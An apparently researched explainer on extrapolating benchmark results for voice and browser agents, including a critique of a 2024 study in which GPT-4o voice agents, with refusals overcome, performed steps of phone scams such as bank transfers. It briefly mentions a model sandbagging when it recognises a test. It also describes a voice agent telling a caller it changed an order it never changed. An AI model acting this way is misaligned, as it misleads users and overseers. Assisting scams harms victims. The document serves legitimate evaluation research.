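# Extrapolating capability evaluations of voice and browser agents

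## What does a test of a voice or browser agent measure, and what does it mean to extrapolate it?

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can use tools, such as a customer database or a web browser, while it talks. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through screenshots, clicks, keystrokes or code, and a browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only with web pages. Both voice and computer-use agents combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out the actions it selects, keeps its memory and determines when to stop. Researchers test these agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of tasks with a rule for scoring each one.

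A test of a voice or browser agent covers one model, in one set-up, on one date. Extrapolating from it means drawing a conclusion about something outside the test, such as next year's model, a better scaffold or a different kind of task. How far the conclusion holds depends on what went into the score, as two short tasks show.

### From an instruction to a score

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 desktop and web tasks. In one of them, the user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved", and the agent has to work out that this means cookies, a word the user never uses.

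The test software starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, from a saved snapshot. The scaffold then sends the model the instruction and a view of the screen, which can be a screenshot, a text listing of the visible buttons and fields (the accessibility tree), or both. The model outputs a line of Python code, such as a click at certain coordinates. The virtual machine runs the code, and the scaffold sends the model the new view. This repeats until the model marks the task as done or impossible, or has used its 15 steps. A script then retrieves the cookies from the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's are gone. An agent that cleared the browsing history but left the cookies would score zero. Across all 369 tasks, the best agent of April 2024 succeeded 12.24% of the time, while computer science students new to the tasks succeeded about 72% of the time.

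A test of a voice agent needs a caller. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated one to test full-duplex voice agents, which can listen and speak at the same time, so either side can interrupt. A language model writes the caller's lines, a speech synthesiser voices them in a chosen accent, and other software adds background noise and drops some of the audio.

In Task 41, the caller, "Mei Patel", has bought a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child. She wants to swap it for the easiest one in the shop, and she suspects she mistyped her address. The agent, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash, first searches the customer database for an email address she never gave. She spells out her name and postcode, and a minute into the call the agent finds her account. It offers her a 500-piece puzzle. She says yes, hears five seconds of silence, and moves on to the address.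 The agent corrects the house number in her profile. When she asks for the same change on her orders, it tells her it has updated the one pending order. She thanks it and hangs up after three minutes.

The scoring software compares the shop's database after the call with how it should look. Four changes were necessary: the address in the profile, the address on each of two orders, and the exchange of the jigsaw. The agent made only the change to the profile, so the call scored 0. It had announced the change to the pending order but never called the tool that makes it.

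A caller's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the agent finished the task. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), another benchmark with simulated callers, the callers said their goal was met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls failed a check against the tool records. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes between producing a tool call, dispatching it, and establishing what happened afterwards, and a test of tool use can stop at any of these steps.

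### What the score belongs to

Five components produced each of these scores.

| Component | Cookie task | Jigsaw call |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any of several, such as GPT-4 | Gemini Live 2.5 Flash |
| Scaffold | Sends screen views, runs the model's code, stops at 15 steps | Streams audio both ways in slices of 200 milliseconds, passes on tool calls |
| Prompt | The instruction and the permitted actions | Shop policy, with advice to have names and emails spelled out |
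| Environment | Virtual machine with Chrome | Simulated caller, street noise, order database |
| Scoring rule | Amazon's cookies are gone | The database matches the correct end state, and the agent said what it had to say |

"The model scores 40%" is shorthand for all five, and changing any of them can change the score even if the model stays the same. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, completed 5.26% of the tasks of Xie and colleagues from screenshots alone and 12.17% when the scaffold added the accessibility tree. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers re-ran a corrected version a year later. OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take, and reached 53.1% and 56.0% inside two elaborate scaffolds written by other groups. Depending on which of these accurate scores was quoted, o3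 could look hopeless or close to the human figure.

Prompts also affect scores, though the evidence for this is weaker and rests on one person's second-hand result. A contributed post on HackerNoon reports that a small model with a short, plain prompt scored about 50% on a test of where to click, while a model about 24 times larger had scored about 20%.

A test's environment can change even when the agent stays the same. For example, speedtest.net removed a button for exporting results, which changed a task that relied on it. Errors in scoring rules are harder to notice. XLANG Lab had marked one customisation of a code editor as impossible, but agents then found an extension that did it.

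Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much this matters for rankings. Their measure is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between the things in the ranking and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance from everything else that could reorder them. A value near 1 means that a repeat of the evaluation would give much the same order. For complete systems, a model together with its scaffold, they found values from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks. For the models on their own the range was 0.148 to 0.841.

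Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking only slightly, by at most about 0.10. Adding tasks reduces the noise from individual tasks, but only adding scaffolds reduces the noise from how well a model happens to suit a scaffold, and most benchmarks have two or three scaffolds. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for example, Anthropic's Claude models did better with a scaffold named BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one named SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would favour one company.

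### Success rate, partial score, repeat reliability, elicitation

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task. An agent that finishes 4 of 10 tasks has a success rate of 40%.

The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. Suppose four tasks have ten checkpoints each and the agent meets 10, 8, 8 and 6 of them. Its partial score is 32 out of 40, or 80%, but its success rate is 25% because it completed only one task. Such gaps are normal on long tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, the best agent has a partial score of 54.8% and a success rate of 20.6%. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently, it would complete only about a quarter of its tasks ($0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$). A forecast has to specify which of the two measures it is about,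 because the partial score can rise for a long time before the agent completes many more tasks.

*DuplexWorld* (2026) defines a voice agent's repeat reliability, written pass^k, as the probability that it succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ attempts. Two agents with the same 80% success rate can differ in repeat reliability. If one has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^4 is $0.8^4$, about 41%. If the other always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, its pass^4 is 80%. A shop could use the second agent as it is by giving it only the tasks it can do. Real voice agents often resemble the first. For the median system in *VAmoS Part Deux*, 45 of the 100 tasks had both passing and failing attempts.

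Elicitation is the effort that evaluators spend on prompts, scaffold and computing power to get a model's best performance. Say a team runs an agent with a stock prompt and it completes 3 of 20 tasks. The team then spends a week rewriting the prompt and doubles the step limit, and the agent completes 9. The first result, 15%, depended on the team's effort as much as on the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a real case from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory bugs in one evaluation, but with another group's scaffold the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt.

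### Four different claims

A voice agent might phone ten restaurants in March and book a table at four of them. People draw at least four conclusions from a result like this, often all at once.

One real success is enough to show that "an AI system can book a table by phone" is true. Barnett and Thiergart see this as what evaluations do well, since a completed task shows conclusively that the system can do that much. The scoring still has to be checked. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route but has a scorer that checks only the waypoints, so a driving route would earn credit. Ten failures, however, would not show that the system can't book a table, because better elicitation might have led to a success.

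"Later agents will do at least this well" is a lower-bound claim. It holds for the best agent available next year if the company still offers the March agent and restaurants still take calls from machines. Browser agents have already lost this kind of access in places, and XLANG Lab lists sites that began blocking automated visitors or demanding proof that the visitor was human. Even if both conditions hold, a particular successor could do worse than the March agent. Showing that it does at least as well takes results from old and new models on the same tasks under the same conditions. Ten calls are also too few to establish a lower bound of 40%, since four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

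A dated forecast, such as "agents will book 90% of tables by the end of next year", requires much more: a series of comparable scores over time and a reason to expect the trend to continue. Some forecasters project the success rate itself. Others project a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that forecasters must adequately elicit the abilities of today's models, track every relevant factor that will change in later ones, and know how those factors affect ability. Their method should also have a track record, which is hard to build over a few generations of models. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't yet support reliable predictions of specific future abilities. Most forecasts don't need to meet such a strict standard,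 since a rough date with a realistic error range can still be useful, but the warning is fair for point estimates.

The last conclusion is that the agent could also cancel a phone contract or argue with an insurer. This is a claim about transfer to other tasks, so it needs results from those tasks or from a representative sample of them. A higher score on restaurant bookings doesn't support it. Barnett and Thiergart note that if an agent answers 60% of a standard question set correctly, it will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks aren't sampled from a question set.

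Each of these steps can fail separately. Reynolds (2026), in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, argues that evidence for one step does not automatically carry over to the next, even when all the evidence is sound. In his legal-research case, a benchmark result and a study of real use are both good evidence, but they do not combine into a single argument.

### Ability and willingness

All of this assumes that the agent attempts the task. Models sometimes refuse, and whether a refusal counts as a failure or a success depends on the test. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested a financial-services agent with simulated callers, and about a third of the scenarios put the agent under adversarial pressure. On some calls the right outcome was to refuse or redirect the caller, so an agent that did whatever it was asked would lose points. In a test of whether criminals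 could misuse an agent, a refusal lowers the success rate.

Counting refusals as failures can make a more capable model look weaker. Suppose an old model attempts all 100 tasks in a misuse test and completes 40. Its successor refuses 70, attempts the other 30 and completes 24. The success rate drops from 40% to 24%, although the new model completed 80% of the tasks it attempted. The 80% isn't a reliable measure of ability either, since those tasks may have been the easy ones.

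Evaluators should at least count refusals separately from failed attempts. To measure ability itself, they need a model that will attempt every task. Barnett and Thiergart mention that evaluators could get closer to this with access to a version of the model without safety training, or with permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the behaviour in question. They also mention a harder case, in which a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. A count of refusals would not reveal this.

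## What did the 2024 study of phone-scam agents find, and what did it predict?

In October 2024, shortly after OpenAI gave developers a version of GPT-4o that could hold live spoken conversations, Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether a voice agent could carry out the actions that common phone scams require (*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, 2024). The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 calls. The researchers then argued for a lower bound on what later agents would be able to do. They also described why calls had failed, so readers can check the argument against the failures.

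### Five tasks, five calls each

Fang and colleagues took the tasks from the Texas Attorney General's list of seven common scams, dropping two that were strictly easier than others on the list. In the remaining five, the agent had to obtain working login details for an email or social media account, transfer cryptocurrency, transfer money out of a bank account, or get a gift card.

Each agent combined GPT-4o with five browser tools and written instructions for one task. The low-level tools let the model read a page's HTML code, go to an address, click on an element, fill in a field, or run a script. The researchers wrote the whole scaffold in 1,051 lines of code, most of which handled live audio. The instructions averaged 232 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. The researchers put little effort into drawing out the model's best performance, so the same model might well have scored higher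 with more work.

GPT-4o refuses to handle people's credentials in some circumstances. The researchers overcame these refusals, so their results show what the model could do but are poor evidence of how often the unmodified product would have complied.

A researcher played a credulous victim on every call, but the websites were real. The researchers checked by hand that money had moved at Bank of America, and they counted a credential task as a success only if the login worked.

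| Task | Successes | 95% interval | Actions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login details, Gmail | 3 of 5 (60%) | 23–88% | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Login details, Instagram | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12–77% | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer, MyMonero | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12–77% | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Gift card, Google Play | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4–62% | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |
| Bank transfer, Bank of America | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4–62% | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
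| All five | 9 of 25 (36%) | 20–55% | | | |

Fang and colleagues report the success rates without confidence intervals. The intervals here are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates compatible with the results of a small number of attempts.

The figures for actions, time and cost come only from successful calls, so those for the bank and gift-card tasks are each based on a single call. Leaving out the failures also makes the agent look cheaper than it was. If the four failed bank calls cost as much as the one that worked, the researchers spent about $12.55 to get one successful transfer. Most of the successful call's cost came from giving the model the bank's long HTML pages as input.

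### How much 25 calls can support

The agent succeeded in nine of 25 calls, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 20% to slightly more than 50%. For the bank transfer alone, the rate could be anywhere from 4%, which would mean the success was lucky, to 62%, which would mean the agent usually succeeds.

Fang and colleagues write that the difficulty of a scam appears to affect the success rate, which is plausible, but five calls per task are too few to establish it. The largest gap is between Gmail, with three successes, and the bank, with one. If the two tasks were equally hard and four of the ten calls succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 52% of the time. The cryptocurrency transfer also took more actions than the gift card, yet succeeded more often.

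The overall interval of 20% to 55% applies to more calls of the same five kinds, with the same agent and websites. It doesn't cover a sixth kind of scam, because the sample for that is only five tasks, which the researchers selected from an official list rather than at random. The average also depends on the selection, and including the two easier tasks would probably have raised it.

None of this affects the claim in the paper's title, because one real bank transfer is enough to show that a voice agent could make one, at least with a cooperative victim.

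### Why Fang and colleagues expected improvement

The researchers describe the capabilities they demonstrated as "a lower bound for future voice-assisted AI agents" and give three reasons to expect more. First, their agents had to fill in individual fields and click individual buttons, and would probably do better with tools that bundle such actions. Second, other agents had improved a great deal with techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Third, base models had improved substantially on many kinds of task over the previous few years, and the researchers expected them to improve at scams too.

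Biometric Update's *Is deepfake detection software ready for voice-enabled AI agents?* quotes a broader version of the forecast, in which better models, scaffolding and prompts would probably produce "even more capable and convincing scam agents". The experiment didn't test how convincing the agents were, because the victim didn't need convincing.

Fang and colleagues report two main causes of failure. For many tasks, most failures came from mishearing. In the Gmail task, for example, the agent got the username or password wrong but completed the other actions correctly. The other cause was complicated websites, especially the bank's, where the agent made mistakes in the actions themselves.

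A more convenient browser tool addresses only the second cause. It could still help a lot there, since just changing how GPT-4V saw the screen more than doubled its score on OSWorld. Retrieval could supply notes on how a particular website works, but it can't recover a password the agent misheard. Only the third reason, better base models, applies to both causes, because GPT-4o did the listening as well as the browsing. But Fang and colleagues support it by citing the original reports on GPT-3 and GPT-4, which cover text and, for GPT-4, images. The prediction may still have been right about speech, but the support they cite is weakest for mishearing, the cause of failure they name first.

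Mishearing also limits how much the other improvements can add. Let $h$ be the probability that the agent hears the credentials correctly and $b$ the probability that it then completes the browser work. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = h \times b$$

and even a perfect browser tool, with $b = 1$, can't raise success above $h$. If mishearing caused both of the failed Gmail calls, then a better browser tool would have added nothing to that task, and the agent would have stayed at 60%.

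The limit for all 25 calls depends on how many of the 16 failures came from mishearing, which Fang and colleagues don't give. If nine did, a flawless browser tool would have fixed the other seven and raised the success rate from 36% to 64%. Flawless hearing with the old browser tools would have raised it to at most 72%, and probably less, because some of the nine misheard calls would then have failed on the website.

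An agent can get around some mishearing by asking the caller to spell things out, so $h$ depends on the prompt as well as the model. The prompt for the 2026 voice agent in the jigsaw call included this advice, but the agent still began by searching for an email address the caller had never given.

### The arithmetic of 26 actions

Small improvements can have large effects on a long task. Suppose, as a simplification that Fang and colleagues don't make, that all 26 actions of the bank transfer must succeed, that each has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, and that they are independent. A success rate of 20% then implies

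$$p^{26} = 0.20, \qquad p = 0.20^{1/26} \approx 0.94$$

so the agent gets about 6% of its actions wrong. If a new model or tool halves this to 3%, the success rate on the whole task rises to $0.97^{26}$, or about 45%. The agent becomes more than twice as likely to finish, although each action is only three percentage points more reliable. High success rates require much more. To complete 90% of transfers, the agent could get only about 0.4% of its actions wrong, a fifteenth of the original rate.

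The 45% forecast is far less precise than it looks, because its starting figure comes from one success in five calls. A true success rate of 4% would imply that 88% of actions succeed, and halving the failure rate per action would then raise the agent's success rate to about 20%. A true rate of 62% would imply that 98% of actions succeed, and the same improvement would raise it to about 79%.

The successful bank transfer also contradicts the assumption that every action must succeed. Five of its 26 actions failed, and the agent retried until it got them right. Its success rate per action on that call was therefore 81%. Under the simple model, an agent with that rate would complete the transfer about four times in a thousand.

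With retries, the number of actions matters less than whether the agent notices a mistake and can recover from it. If the transfer requires 21 steps and each attempt at a step works 81% of the time, an agent that may retry each step once completes 45% of transfers, and one that may retry each step twice completes 86%. Better recovery can raise the success rate as much as better actions can, and a forecast based only on errors per action will leave out this improvement.

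These figures are much higher than the one success in five that the researchers observed. Five calls is a small sample, and the 81% comes from a call that succeeded, so the failed calls may have gone worse from the start. Retries may also help less than this calculation implies, because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. An agent that has misread a page will often misread it again in the same way. One misheard password can make every later action on a call fail, and a website may lock the account after several wrong attempts.

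### What could make the lower bound false?

As with the restaurant calls, it is much safer to predict a minimum score for the best agent available than for every later agent. Someone will very likely be able to build a voice agent at least as capable as the one from 2024, but a particular new commercial agent could easily complete fewer than 36% of these tasks. Fang and colleagues don't specify whether their prediction is about the best agent or every later one. They also give no date or score, so few results could clearly contradict it.

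Refusals matter mainly if the claim covers every new commercial agent. OpenAI had already built safeguards around GPT-4o's audio features before the study. PaymentsJournal's *New ChatGPT Model Can Be Exploited for Voice Scams* reports that OpenAI responded to the study by saying its next version would be its safest yet. That promise is only weak evidence that later models refuse such tasks more often. Settling the question would require measuring their refusal rate on the same five tasks.

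Changes to websites can lower even the best agent's score. The study used live commercial sites, and any of them could redesign a form or add a login check, which a bank might do to stop fraud.

Other defences work on the victim's side of the call. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants follow a simulated phishing call in five stages while an AI system gives them alerts of varying strength. In *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, Joeun Kang, Choi and colleagues tested language models as detectors of such calls. Some large models were fairly stable across several tasks, but accuracy was low at identifying a call's topic and dialogue structure. Good detection could make scams much less successful in practice, but it would not change the results if the 2024 test were repeated, because a researcher instructed to cooperate would be on the other end of the line.

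### The missing half: persuasion

A real scam needs a victim who complies and an agent that then completes the actions:

$$P(\text{scam}) = P(\text{victim complies}) \times P(\text{agent completes the actions} \mid \text{victim complies})$$

Fang and colleagues measured only the second factor and name the omission of persuasion as a major limitation. Because doubtful victims can only lower the success rate, 36% is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound on the real-world success of the agent they tested.

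In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an AI system make live phone calls to 240 participants. ("Vishing," or voice phishing, means using phone calls to trick people into revealing information or sending money.) The participants played employees of a fictitious company who had access to sensitive information, and the researchers divided them into four groups with increasingly detailed warnings, starting with none. Overall, 52% gave the caller sensitive information. The figure was 77% without a warning and 33% with the strongest one. The secrets were invented, which probably made participants less careful with them, and Figueiredo and colleagues say that their results don't extrapolate directly to the real world.

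*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, July 2026), the larger and more recent study, reports a survey experiment with 4,100 American adults and in-depth interviews with another 12 people. The survey participants listened to a recording or read a transcript of a scam call. The researchers produced the calls with six voice systems, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode and a model from Sesame, and made human versions for comparison. Participants then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

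Across five categories of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at up to 36%, when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The best predictor of compliance the researchers measured was how persuasive a participant found the caller. The best voices, most notably Sesame's, were rated similarly to human voices. Heiding and colleagues think the main present risk is cheap automation rather than unusual persuasiveness. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the six voice systems.

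The survey's sample is far larger than those in the 2024 studies, but respondents couldn't talk back to the caller and had nothing to lose. On a real call, someone who answered "unsure" might hang up, and someone who answered "no" might give in to a caller who responded to their doubts. The experiment also involved no browser or bank account, so the 16.5% doesn't measure whether agents had become better at Fang and colleagues' tasks.

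The drop from 52% in 2024 to 16.5% in 2026 also can't show a trend in persuasion, such as people becoming more careful or AI callers becoming worse. The first figure counts what people did on a live call in a role-play, while the second counts what people said they might do after hearing a recording.

Multiplying 16.5% by 36% does not give a reliable estimate that about 6% of AI scam calls would succeed. The formula above requires both numbers to describe the same agent, scams and victims, and they don't. The two factors also influence each other. A suspicious victim interrupts, hesitates and mumbles a password, which makes mishearing more likely. An agent that struggles with a website leaves the victim waiting in silence, with time to reconsider.

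### No repetition with later models

No published study appears to have repeated the five tasks with a later model, although a short search could have missed one. Later research on automated scams has looked at other parts of the problem. For example, Sanket Badhe's 2025 paper on agents that simulate human-level scam calls, cited in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), is about the conversation rather than the browser. The lower-bound claim therefore appears untested on the original tasks, and the evidence for it comes from later agents' results on other benchmarks.

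Repeating the study exactly would be difficult. Fang and colleagues kept their code private, partly so that criminals couldn't use it and partly to give companies such as OpenAI time to build defences. Other researchers would have to write their own scaffold and use the websites as they are now. If the success rate changed, they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the model.

A comparison with a later agent would also need more calls. If the later agent made another 25, it would have to succeed on at least 17 of them (68%) to be clearly better than the 2024 agent, which succeeded on nine, by a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level). It would be clearly worse if it succeeded on two or fewer. A result of 3 to 16 successes would leave open whether agents had improved.

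Reports from outside the laboratory show that criminals use the technology, but they don't give a success rate either. AARP, the American association for older people, reports an analysis by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab of 531,000 fraud reports, in which scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. Victims can be wrong about whether a scam used AI, and a scam with one cloned voice message counts as much as one with an autonomous agent. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a clearer case, a criminal product discovered by the security company Group-IB in which a language model conducts the entire conversation. That model is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one Fang and colleagues tested two years earlier. Criminals evidently don't always use the strongest model available, so the agents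 victims encounter may be much less capable than a forecast for the best agents would suggest.

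## How are scores projected onto later models?

Fang and colleagues gave reasons to expect better voice agents but did not forecast a score or a date. Forecasting a score for a given date requires a rule for extrapolating from past results. Some forecasters extend a curve through past scores. Others forecast a model's general ability and convert it into a score, or forecast the length of the tasks an agent will be able to complete. Researchers developed these methods mostly on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so applying them to computer-use agents is a further extrapolation.

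### Fitting a curve to past scores

The simplest forecast plots the best scores so far against the models' release dates and extends the pattern. A straight line is the wrong pattern, because a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. On OSWorld, the best agent scored 12.24% in April 2024, and Epoch AI reports 42.5% for the best agent about a year later. A line through these two scores passes 100% in early 2027 and is below 0% before late 2023.

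Scores also bend before they reach these limits. While a model is too weak for even the easiest tasks in a benchmark, it can improve a lot without its score moving. Once it can do nearly all of them, there is little left to gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approximate this with an S-shaped curve, as most forecasters do. The usual choice is the logistic function

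$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The forecast is then

$$\text{score} = \sigma(ax + b)$$

where $x$ is the release date, $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises and $b$ sets when. On this curve the score $p$ doesn't grow at a constant rate, but its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, do. A rise of 1 in the log-odds takes a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 5% to 13% or from 90% to 96%.

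The log-odds rose by about 1.67 between the two OSWorld scores. Repeating that rise gives 80% in spring 2026 and 95% a year later, while the straight line gives 73% and 103%. The two projections are close over one year in the middle of the range but far apart near the top.

The S-curve is least reliable when all the scores are still low, because one task more or less can move the projected date by a year or more. Suppose the best agent completes 1 task in 100 one year and 3 the next. The curve then reaches 50% about three years after the second year. It would take five and a half years if the agent had completed 2 tasks in the second year, and a little over two if it had completed 4.

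Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, so a forecast that assumes a ceiling of 100% will be too high near the top of the curve.

Release date is a proxy for everything that improved between earlier and later models, including training methods, computing power and, if the scores come from a public leaderboard, scaffolds. Extending a curve of scores against release date assumes that all of these will keep improving at the same combined rate.

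### Forecasting general ability first

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether forecasts improve when they use a general measure of ability as an intermediate step. They tried two measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. A model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which models. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

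With Elo, the forecast takes three steps:

1. Take the frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model, and fit a straight line from release date $x$ to Elo rating $z$, so that $z = cx + d$.
2. Take all the models that have both a rating and a benchmark score, and fit an S-curve from one to the other, $\text{score} = \sigma(ez + f)$.
3. Choose a future date, read the expected rating off the line, and convert it into a score with the curve.

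Substituting the line into the curve gives

$$\text{score} = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$$

which is an S-curve in the release date, just as before. The detour changes only which data determine its shape. A new agent benchmark may have scores from only a handful of frontier models, and fitting a trend to those alone is risky. Many more models have Elo ratings, so the trend over time can come from them, and models behind the frontier can help to show how ratings relate to scores.

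Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods by backtesting, which means pretending not to know the later results and trying to predict them. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives each method's typical error on frontier models, in percentage points. (It is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

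| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced the error of forecasts that started from release date, but greatly increased the error of those that started from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their agent forecasts because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating.

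The backtest supports those forecasts less than it appears to. Its six benchmarks test skills such as following instructions and answering questions, not acting as an agent. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended about a year ahead. The error figures are also noisy because few models are at the frontier.

### Two forecasts for one benchmark

Pimpale and colleagues' main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

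They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast, 54%, used only results from their own scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast, 87%, also used results from the public leaderboard. (The paper's opening list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.) The 33-point gap reflects how much work people put into the scaffold, not a disagreement about how fast models improve.

The score recorded at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest and equal to only about three months of predicted progress. That is a good result for a forecast made a year ahead, but it is only one result. It also doesn't test the low-elicitation forecast, because that would require running a late-2025 model in the original simple scaffold.

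Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had no term for inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Models that reason at length before answering were just arriving and could have pushed scores above the trend. Surprisingly, the forecast was still too high, even though these models spread during the following year. One possible reason is that the method assumed a ceiling of 100%, but a single miss can't settle this.

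The uncertainty was much larger for other benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

They make no forecast for computer use and mention OSWorld only as a noteworthy benchmark they left out. Extending the method to OSWorld would take more than adding its scores, because a chat rating reflects how much people like a model's answers, and many early failures on OSWorld had nothing to do with that. Xie and colleagues examined a sample of 550 failures and found that more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A model's chat rating and its clicking accuracy could change independently.

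Ho and colleagues do without an outside rating. They estimated the capability $C$ of 179 models and the difficulty $D$ of 38 benchmarks together, from 1,324 scores, with the formula

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

where $\alpha$ is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because benchmarks overlap in the models that took them, a model that never took an easy test can still share a scale with one that never took a hard test. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

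Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models appeared just afterwards.

A single capability score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A computer-use agent needs to plan and to read a screen, so a forecast from general capability could be too high or too low. Ho and colleagues advise checking for specialisation before using their trend to forecast an individual benchmark.

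### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, forecast the length of task that agents can complete. They work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. Then they ran 13 models on the tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve for every model:

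$$\text{success} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

- $t$ is the time a skilled human takes to complete the task.
- $h$ is the model's time horizon. For a task with $t = h$ the bracket is zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is 50%.
- $\beta$ is the slope, which describes how strongly success depends on the length of the task.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from before.

The base-2 logarithms count doublings. If $\beta$ is 0.6, roughly the average on METR's tasks, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio when they measured 80% horizons directly.

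The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Since 2024 it may have doubled every four months.

A time horizon has no maximum, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a curve that levels off. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The task set still limits what can be measured, though, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

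A horizon also predicts success on any particular task less well than the formula implies, because length explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

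A horizon can be converted back into a score. If $h$ doubles every $d$ months, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by $\beta/d$ each month, so the score on such tasks again follows an S-curve over time.

### Extending the horizon to computer use

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld and a set of browser tasks called WebArena. Horizons in software and reasoning were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

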